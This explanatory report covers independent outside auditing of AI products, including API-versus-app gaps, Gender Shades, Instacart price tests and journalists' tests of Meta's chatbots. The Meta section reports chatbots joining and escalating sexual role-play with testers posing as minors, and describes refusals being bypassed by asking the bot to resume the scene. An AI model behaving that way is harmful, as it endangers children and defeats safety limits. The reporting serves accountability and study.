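# Independent Journalism and Outside Auditing of AI Products

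## What it means to test an AI product from outside

In outside testing, people who do not work for an AI company examine products it has already released. Outside testers include journalists, academics, campaign groups and auditors. Some need only a customer account, while others need the company to give them access to its records. An audit systematically tests a product or a company against a stated question or standard and reports the result. The practice is older than chatbots. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a score that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and reported that it wrongly marked black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

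### The model and the product

An AI model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. An AI product is what customers use through an app or a website. It includes the model, the company's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), filters on inputs and outputs, web search, memory of past conversations, and sometimes a router, which is software that picks which of several models will answer. Software developers can instead send requests to a model through a programming interface, or API, which lets one person ask it thousands of questions cheaply. Most published tests use the API, and their readers tend to assume that the results also hold for the app.

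AI systems often perform differently through a programming interface (API) than in the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts by both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They used nine standard tests covering general ability, social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (the habit of siding with the user). They ran every question five times and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other, so that an update in between could not explain a difference. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and also more consistent from one run to the next. On the bias test, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking beat its GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lost to it in the chat product.

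The same team then tried to make the programming interface imitate the app by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. The answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the accuracy gap barely changed. Companies do not disclose exactly which model version each app uses, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models rather than from the layers the app adds. The distinction makes no difference to customers, but it matters to anyone trying to find the cause of a fault.

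Shopping advice also varies with how users access the model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's consumer interface drew mostly on editorial and product-review sites, while the programming interface drew more on manufacturers and brands.

For harmful behaviour the gap can be much larger. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theory. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the chat product and half through the programming interface. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat product. With ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Each model had only 14 conversations per route, and the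 human graders agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The reversal is a bigger problem for testers, because it means they can't use a standard correction to convert results from one route to the other.

Products also change after release, often without notice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's programming interface with a benchmark run from August. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones roughly tenfold in August, but helpful ones led by a similar margin in October, even though the model's name had not changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

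Testing before release can catch a danger before it reaches any customer, and the tester may see things that no customer will. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside assessors early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, so that they could probe the models' underlying capabilities. But a tester at that stage has to guess how people will use the finished product. Real users may talk for hours, come back the next day, and leave the memory feature on. Even Kirgis and colleagues, who tested the live product, could not measure the effect of memory, which they suspect makes delusions worse.

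### Who the testers are

News organisations pay reporters with money from subscribers, advertisers or donors. Reporters answer to an editor and, if they get something badly wrong, to a court. Academics depend on universities and grants, and answer to ethics boards, peer reviewers and funders. Wang and colleagues, for example, list as funders American science and health agencies and private foundations such as the MacArthur Foundation and Good Ventures. Campaign groups rely on donations and grants, and answer to their boards and supporters, many of whom gave money because they already believed there was a problem. Consumer bodies answer chiefly to the members whose subscriptions support them, though some also take public money.

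A hired auditor is usually paid by the company it audits and answers to that company under a contract. A small group of specialist organisations, such as the non-profit METR, falls somewhere between hired auditors and academics. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and AI companies together fund this field, and estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred people working full time on the most advanced AI.

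Government testers are publicly funded and answer to ministers and legislatures. The largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Ten members, including the United States, Kenya and the European Union, work together on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026). Public funding does not by itself give testers access to companies, however. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, developers took part in these assessments voluntarily.

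### "Third-party" and "independent"

Auditors conventionally classify audits by who conducts them, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies this scheme to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a business partner, or someone the partner hires, examines it. For example, a police force might check a face-recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. By this convention, the work of journalists, academics and non-profits is not auditing, although Raji and colleagues credit it with some of the most important discoveries of bias and harm.

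*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts a contractor hired by the developer as a second party and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. This usage makes the financial relationship clear, but it conflicts with how the AI industry uses the term. It is simpler to call an audit third-party whenever the auditor neither makes nor buys the product, and to state separately who paid for the audit and who controlled publication.

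OpenAI's programme shows why those two facts need stating. The company calls some of its outside assessments "independent evaluations". It offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts released by OpenAI treat the assessor's work product as confidential information, but one excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about versions already on general release without written approval.

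Much of this is sensible, since a company can hardly lend out an unreleased model without some promise of secrecy. Several critical organisations, including METR, have published reports after such a review. But readers cannot tell what the company asked the assessor to leave out. The assessor also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, access to the next model depends on the company's goodwill.

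### What a tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and can retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two, giving a partial view of the model's internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation, details of how the company deploys the system, and the results of the company's own tests.

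For a released product five kinds of access matter, and each leaves a different question open.

| What the tester can see | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs through an ordinary account | Does the app offer a helpline to a user who mentions suicide? | Did the model write that reply, or did a filter step in? |
| Bulk queries through a programming interface | Over thousands of otherwise identical prompts, does the model's advice change with the name of the person asking? | Do customers of the app get the same advice? |
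| Model internals | Can retraining bring out a dangerous ability that the model normally hides or refuses to use? | How many customers have met a harmful answer? |
| Records of real use | How often do conversations turn to self-harm, and what does the product reply? | How would the product respond to a request that nobody has yet made? |
| Internal documents and staff | Did managers know of a fault before release? | Does the product on sale today still have that fault? |

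*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being tested and requires no knowledge of how that system works. Black-box tests also let the auditor try situations that have not yet come up in real use. This is a good argument for testing outputs rather than reviewing paperwork, but it holds for a consumer product only if the tester queries the product itself and not a closely related system.

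Casper and colleagues argue that such queries are useful but not enough. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses affect the results. They also miss rare failures. A company that knows the test questions can change its product's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the benefit of deeper access seems to depend on the task.

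These objections apply most strongly to claims that a product is safe. A journalist who shows that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice has proved that it can happen, and doesn't need access to the model's weights to do so. Showing that it never happens, or even that it rarely happens, would take far more than a user account. Records of real use would help most in showing that it is rare, but outsiders seldom see them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some studies of how people use their chatbots, but outsiders have to trust the figures, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Most evaluators have the same access as any member of the public.

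### Who decides who may test

Under company-chosen access, the company decides who may test and on what conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues for careful selection. Its members want assessors to prove they can protect sensitive material before receiving any, and to receive only the minimum the work requires, because training data and model weights are valuable trade secrets. A version of a model without safeguards would be as useful to a criminal as to a tester, and anyone who reads a published trick for beating a filter can use it. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a programming interface to extract training data or copy a model's abilities into another model. Sharing records of real use could also expose other people's private conversations.

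Companies also worry about bad tests. The Frontier Model Forum complains that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in testing AI with knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The evidence on apps and programming interfaces partly supports this complaint. A reporter who had tested ChatGPT-4o only through the programming interface would have told readers that it behaved almost twice as badly as the app they were using. But the company can fix this error by offering testers a programming interface that matches the app, as Kirgis and colleagues ask. And none of these concerns explains why the company should pick its own examiners, when it has an obvious interest in who they are.

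Under vetted access, a public authority or an independent body, rather than the company, decides who qualifies to test a product. The main reason for it is that private data and model internals can reach critics the company would have turned down, while someone still checks their competence and security. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with an oversight body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Much depends on whom the authority treats as eligible. Raji and colleagues objected in 2022 that the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, granted outsiders access only if they were academic researchers, a category that leaves out most reporters and campaigners.

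Open good-faith access lets anyone test a product without prior approval if they follow published rules of conduct, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argue for legal protection along these lines. They write that independent testers have found many flaws in released models, often unanticipated ones, yet only a small group that the companies select has legal permission to look. They add that companies' terms of use, which forbid some of this research, deter honest testers more than malicious ones. Under their proposal, a tester who broke the rules would lose protection afterwards. They concede that a company may struggle to tell a researcher from an attacker, so for protection against account suspension, they accept that someone may have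 to review testers in advance, or at least after an unfair suspension. They suggest that independent third parties could help.

An open rule of this kind suits ordinary accounts and programming interfaces, which the public can already use. It would be a poor way to give out model weights or users' conversations, because penalizing a leak afterward cannot undo it.

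## Two audits followed by changes to the product

Companies sometimes change a product after outsiders publish its faults, as Meta did with its chatbot rules and xAI did with Grok's image tool. Proving that publication caused the change is harder, because companies revise their products all the time. Two audits give better evidence of this than most. One tested face-analysis software in 2017, and a follow-up a year later retested it along with products the first audit had not covered. In the other, volunteers compared grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart in 2025, and the company then publicly explained why it was backing down.

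### Face analysis in 2017

By 2017 several companies were selling software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether it worked equally well for everyone. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research. Microsoft was one of the companies they tested, so in its case the audit came partly from inside.

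Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to answer the question. They made up 4.4% of the people in one set released by an American standards agency. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and European countries lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. The researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another, because a rating from a photograph can easily be off by one type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

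In April and May 2017 the researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. They saw only the outputs, as any customer would. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product assigned to the wrong sex.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
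| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's product was nearly 94% accurate overall, but it got 20.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and no lighter-skinned men. Its error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all people with darker skin, so splitting the results by only sex or only skin type would have hidden much of the problem.

The photographs might have explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were of comparable quality and the members had the widest spread of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's classifier made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, misclassifying 23.8% of them. However, the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the comparison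 between women is rough.

It is less clear why the products failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or gender presentations that were rare in the companies' training photographs. Face++ had a low error rate on darker-skinned men, which also suggests that skin colour was not the only cause. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) cites experiments in which skin type alone had a minimal effect on the result. The cause affects what a company would have to do to fix the errors.

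The test used only the labels "male" and "female", because the products did, so it could not show how the products treat transgender people. It also used official portraits, which are easier to classify because the pose is steady and the lighting is decent. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

### The same products a year later

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products in August 2018 with the same portraits. They added two products, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a smaller American firm. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it. The table again gives error rates in per cent.

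| Product | Named in the first audit? | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |

For darker-skinned women, the error rate fell by about 18 percentage points at IBM, 19 at Microsoft and 30 at Face++. This eliminated most of the errors at Microsoft and Face++ and about half at IBM.

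In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos were well behind the companies named in the audit, and Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to the rates IBM and Face++ had started with. All of the companies should have been roughly level if the whole industry had been improving at the same pace. The named companies also improved most for the group that the audit had singled out. Both facts fit the idea that publication pushed them to act.

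The results don't prove that the first audit caused the improvements, mainly because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017. Amazon's product might have improved as much as IBM's from a worse start, and the table would look the same. There were also only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the ones in the first audit at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and held large market shares. Companies like that may update their products often whether or not anyone criticises them, and some of the new versions may already have been in preparation.

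The gap between the two groups of companies also depends on which ones are compared. IBM, the worst of the named companies in 2018, misclassified about 46 of the roughly 271 darker-skinned women, and Kairos misclassified about 61, a small difference of 15 faces. And since the second test reused the first one's portraits, a company could have done well by tuning its product to faces of that kind, without improving as much on photographs from a street camera. The audit probably sped up repairs to a fault the companies had not been measuring in public, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

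### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the result. Its product, Rekognition, had drawn particular attention because its customers included police forces. Matt Wood, who then ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, replied in January 2019 that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex. Wood argued that the results could not be used to judge facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. Wood also objected that the researchers had used an out-of-date version. Amazon reported that a newer version, tested on similar parliamentary portraits and a large public collection of faces, made no false matches at the 99% confidence setting the company recommended.

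Buolamwini answered that a company that finds bias in one face product has good reason to doubt its others and should check them all. Amazon was right to distinguish guessing sex from recognising individuals. Researchers who study demographic gaps treat the two as separate subjects, and *Gender Shades* had left it to future work to find out whether the gaps in one carried over to the other. But Amazon also sold the sex-guessing feature, and a test of matching does not rebut a finding about that feature. The complaint about versions has some force, since the results were five months old when Amazon replied, but they did describe what customers were getting in August 2018.

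IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. That month, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the features of its Face service that inferred sex, age and emotion, and it gave existing customers until mid-2023 to stop using them. The 2020 announcements came during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

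### Why one shopper cannot find a personal price

A face classifier gives the same answer no matter who submits the photograph, but a shopping app can show different people different prices, and a person testing it alone cannot tell.

In a hypothetical example, a tester opens a grocery app and sees a jar of honey for $6.00. The next day it costs $6.60. The shop may have raised its price overnight, or the app may have moved the tester into a different group of customers, and the tester can't tell which from the screen. A second account doesn't help much, because the company might recognise the phone or happen to put both accounts in the same group.

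Now suppose that ten volunteers look up the same honey at the same shop at the same moment. Six see $6.00 and four see $6.60. Because the shop and the time are the same for everyone, the app must be showing different prices to different people.

The pool can also suggest why some customers see a higher price. Suppose five of the ten are new customers and five are long-standing ones. If two from each group see the higher price, the result gives no sign that a customer's history matters. If all four who see it are long-standing customers, history may affect the price, because chance alone would produce that split only about once in 42 tries.

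The number of volunteers also matters. If one customer in ten gets an unusual price, there is a 35% chance that none of ten volunteers will get it. With 40 volunteers, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

### The Instacart test

Instacart lets customers order from many American supermarkets through one app. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software tests different prices on shoppers. Three organisations investigated whether shoppers were seeing different prices: Consumer Reports, a membership organisation that tests products; Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic think tank; and More Perfect Union, a non-profit newsroom.

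Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes five tests run in September 2025 at three Safeway and two Target stores in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio. For four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store in the app and filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Most chose store pickup so that delivery could not affect the price.

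The headline figure of 437 shoppers includes everyone who sent in prices, but the researchers analysed only 193 of the submissions because the rest were incomplete or wrong. Some volunteers had picked the larger box of cereal, or a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul. Dropping these entries made the result more reliable, since the price of the wrong box would have looked like a different price for the right one.

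Of the items tested, 74% appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices at once, from $3.99 to $4.79. The largest gap for any item was 23%, and among the items that varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Whole baskets differed by about 7% on average. Shoppers fell into groups that saw identical prices for every item, which looks like deliberate sorting.

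Location was still a possible explanation, because the people on the video calls were scattered across the country. So for the fifth test, the researchers gathered volunteers in a conference room about a mile from a Washington Safeway. Fourteen of them supplied usable results, which looked the same as those from the calls. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

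The volunteers were mostly people already involved with Consumer Reports or More Perfect Union, and all were comfortable with video calls and screenshots. Groundwork Collaborative acknowledges that the volunteers do not represent the American population. That is a small problem for showing that the prices differed, but a bigger one for estimating how many customers paid more.

Some of the campaigners' larger claims are less well supported than the measurements. They projected that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends annually on groceries. The projection assumes that the same family is shown higher prices week after week, which nobody tested. One shopper whose basket had the lowest total was shown the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

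Gardner and Gedye's (2026) slides for a United Nations working group on consumer protection, also titled *Same Cart Different Price*, list as a main finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. In the original report, that figure comes from a single Safeway in Seattle. At the Target in Saint Paul, about a quarter of shoppers got the lowest total. The slides contrast the 92% figure with Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, but both can be true if the standard price is not the lowest one.

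### Whether the tests used AI or personal data

Instacart objected to the way others described its tests, saying the price differences came from "limited, short-term and randomized tests" by some of its retail partners (TechSpot, 2025). But Groundwork Collaborative documented that Instacart's website had invited retailers to "optimize your pricing with AI" and promised growth through "dynamic pricing". It is therefore fair to say that Instacart sold the tool as AI, though it is unclear how much AI went into any particular price. Customers can be split at random without AI, and a screenshot looks the same whether a learned model or a simple rule chose the prices.

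The limited evidence on personal data favours Instacart. The researchers compared prices with the volunteers' age, race, sex and income, and in some tests with how often they had used the app, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. With 193 people spread over five tests, the study could have missed a weak link, but probably not a strong one. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, also notes that the study did not establish that personal data caused the price differences.

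The campaigners still had grounds for suspicion. Gardner and Gedye point to patents held by Instacart and Eversight that describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart told them that the patents used broad language to keep its options open. It also conceded that food brands advertising on the platform may use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Patents describe methods a company has considered, and only its internal records could show whether it used them.

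Instacart told the testers that retailers set and control their own prices on the platform. But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then contradicted its earlier statement, acknowledging that it automatically collected Target's public prices from the web and added a charge of its own. It had been testing how large that charge should be.

### What Instacart stopped

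The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately, and that retailers could no longer use Eversight to run them on its platform. Two families ordering the same item from the same store at the same time would now see the same price. Instacart had told the researchers before publication that the Target tests were over.

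Instacart stopped its pricing tests, but retailers may still charge different prices at different stores. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, the company will also keep letting retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts on customers. Two people could therefore still pay different amounts for the same box of crackers if only one is offered a discount.

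The link between publication and change is clearer here than in the face-analysis case. The change came only 13 days after publication, and Instacart cited the coverage and its customers' reaction, conceding that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". But government pressure was also building. Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool* described a formal demand for information about Eversight from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. Instacart's shares fell by about 10% in after-hours trading. The face-analysis researchers measured the products again, whereas the evidence that Instacart's price tests ended is the company's own announcement.

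### Inquiries and laws up to late 2026

At least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the FTC within two weeks of publication. A letter of 17 December, released by Senator Klobuchar's office (2025), repeated the study's figures and called the practice "dynamic pricing". Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill against prices based on personal data on the day the findings appeared. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and questioned whether it was obeying a state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the FTC, announced on 18 December, concerned delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests.

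New state laws followed. New Jersey's governor signed one in July 2026. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that it stops businesses from using personal information to charge shoppers different prices for identical products. A Maryland law took effect on 1 October. CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* describes it as a ban on grocery prices that change in real time or draw on surveillance data.

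Not all of this can be credited to the Instacart test, because legislators in several states had proposed similar bills earlier in 2025 and New York's disclosure law was already in force when the findings came out. The laws also address a practice the test did not find. As PYMNTS describes it, the New Jersey ban would not seem to cover a purely random price test, which is what Instacart says it was running.

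The FTC has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 it asked for public comment on an enforcement policy against individual prices based on personal data. Groundwork Collaborative's *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026) presents this step as following from the group's own investigation. On 28 October the agency ordered nine companies, among them Instacart, Target, Walmart, Uber and Delta Air Lines, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. Each company must document the data and tools behind its prices, which the volunteers could not examine. The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to reply, and the FTC can ask a federal court to compel any that refuse.

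## Meta's chatbot rules and the inquiries that followed

Unlike the Instacart volunteers, reporters who investigated Meta's chatbots in 2025 obtained both test results and the company's internal rules. In April the Wall Street Journal published the results of conversations between the chatbots and test accounts, some posing as minors. In August Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. Jeff Horwitz wrote both stories, according to *Incident 1040* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI.

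### The Wall Street Journal's test accounts

Meta runs chatbots inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They include Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and characters that users design with Meta's AI Studio tool and that other people can talk to. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) began when people who knew about Meta's internal discussions told the paper that staff in several departments were worried about sexual role-play between chatbots and minors.

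The paper started testing in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations over several months. It registered some Instagram accounts as belonging to 13-year-olds, and testers began some conversations by giving an age and school grade. Testers also posed as adults talking to characters that presented themselves as children. They tried characters that Meta recommended as popular and the voices that Meta had licensed from well-known actors.

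Both Meta AI and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with testers posing as minors, and sometimes escalated it themselves. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the previous scene. The chatbots were no more restrained when they used actors' licensed voices, although Meta had assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

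After the Journal shared its findings, and before the story ran on 26 April, Meta changed the product. It made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. In the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play with users who said they were under age. Their accounts were presumably registered with adult birthdates. If so, the new limit depended on the registered age and did not protect a child who had lied about it when signing up. The Journal had also sent Meta transcripts from one sexualised character in February, and the character was still available two months later.

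Instagram then closed AI Studio to minors. 404 Media confirmed this in *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* by trying to open it from several accounts with under-18 birthdates. The timing suggests that the Journal's story played a part, but it may only have sped up the block, because the Journal had reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already approved barring registered teenagers from user-made characters.

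### Was the testing unrepresentative?

In its statement to the Journal, Meta called the tests manipulative and unlike the way most people use AI companions. A spokesman called that kind of use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

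The objection is right about frequency. The testers were looking for failures, chose the scenarios themselves and kept going after a refusal. The article uses words such as "often" and "regularly" and doesn't report how many of the conversations went wrong. Even an exact count would have shown only how the chatbots respond to a determined tester, not how many teenagers had received such replies.

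But the Journal's main finding was that this could happen at all. Meta had told parents that its AI tools were available to everyone and followed guidelines on what they could produce, but the tests showed that those guidelines did not reliably protect a 13-year-old. Getting past them didn't always take hours of manipulation, either. A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user gave an age of 13. A teenager who wants this kind of role-play may well ask again after a refusal, as the testers did.

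Meta's 0.02% is less reassuring than it looks because it measures the share of responses that were sexual, not the share of teenagers who received them. If 1,000 teenagers each got 500 replies in a month, 100 of the 500,000 replies would be sexual at Meta's rate. Those 100 replies could go to 100 different teenagers, a tenth of the group, or to five teenagers who get 20 each. The percentage also depends on how Meta defined sexual content and whether it knew who was under 18, and outsiders couldn't check either.

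Meta has since used similar methods on its competitors. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the contractors reportedly used fake teen accounts. The project suggests that Meta considers posing as teenagers a useful way to test chatbots, though it doesn't answer the company's point about frequency, which applies equally to its own tests.

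### What Meta had approved

An outside tester who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can't tell whether the safeguards failed or the company had decided to allow that answer. Unnamed Meta employees told the Journal that the company had deliberately loosened its limits under pressure from Zuckerberg, who thought the team was being too cautious, and had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards, so readers had to decide whether to believe him or the employees.

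On 14 August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on a Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It ran to more than 200 pages and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist.

The standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children and to compliment a child's looks, though they limited sexual descriptions of children under 13. They also allowed a chatbot to produce false information about a living person if it added a disclaimer, and to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. It could make pictures of elderly people being punched, but without gore. For one specific sexualised request about Taylor Swift, the standards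 suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on them inconsistently and had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. Meta declined to provide the updated rules.

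The passages on children stayed in Meta's rules after the Journal's investigation. By April, Meta had changed what Meta AI would say to registered teenagers, but it left the written permission in place until a reporter asked about it in August. Testing the product could not have revealed this, because a chatbot that has stopped giving an answer behaves the same whether or not the written rule has changed.

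Meta disputed that the passages were policy. It told Fox News that its policies prohibit sexualised content about children, and that separate from these were hundreds of examples and notes written by teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios". It said the examples in question were errors that contradicted the policies. The document did include a caution that its standards were not necessarily ideal or even preferable answers. But a contractor deciding whether a reply is acceptable will probably look for the nearest example, so a wrong example can influence training even when the general policy is right. How much that happened here is unknown. Reuters did not trace any chatbot reply to a particular passage, and the document doesn't show how often the chatbots did what it allowed.

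The document is valuable because it shows what Meta intended. In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called such documents some of the best available evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave. He found it understandable that Meta had kept the rules confidential, but wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions.

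### Letters, warnings and orders

A group of senators had already written to Zuckerberg about the Journal's story on the account tests. They sent the letter on 29 April 2025, three days after the story ran (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). The response to the internal document was faster and much broader.

Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the day after Reuters published its report. In a letter of 15 August, which the senator's office released as *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), Hawley gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft and version of the standards, a list of the products they governed, the internal safety reviews that mentioned minors, and records showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. Hawley wanted to know, among other things, whether Meta had misled the public or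 regulators about its safeguards, and a rule the company had approved is better evidence of that than a bad reply from a chatbot.

Ten senators from both parties, including Hawley, sent Zuckerberg 11 questions on 19 August and requested answers by 1 September. Their letter, released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025), asked for the updated rules and asked which teams had approved the original ones. On 8 September, Democratic senator Edward Markey (2025) asked for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how Meta used them to develop and test its chatbots. He complained that Meta had ignored his 2023 advice to keep minors away from its chatbots.

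State officials acted in the same weeks. Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on 18 August, though PPC Land says it concerned privacy and chatbots that misleadingly offered mental-health services. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) presents the letter as a response to the Meta document. The attorneys general cited reporting by the Journal and Reuters, as 404 Media noted, and warned companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

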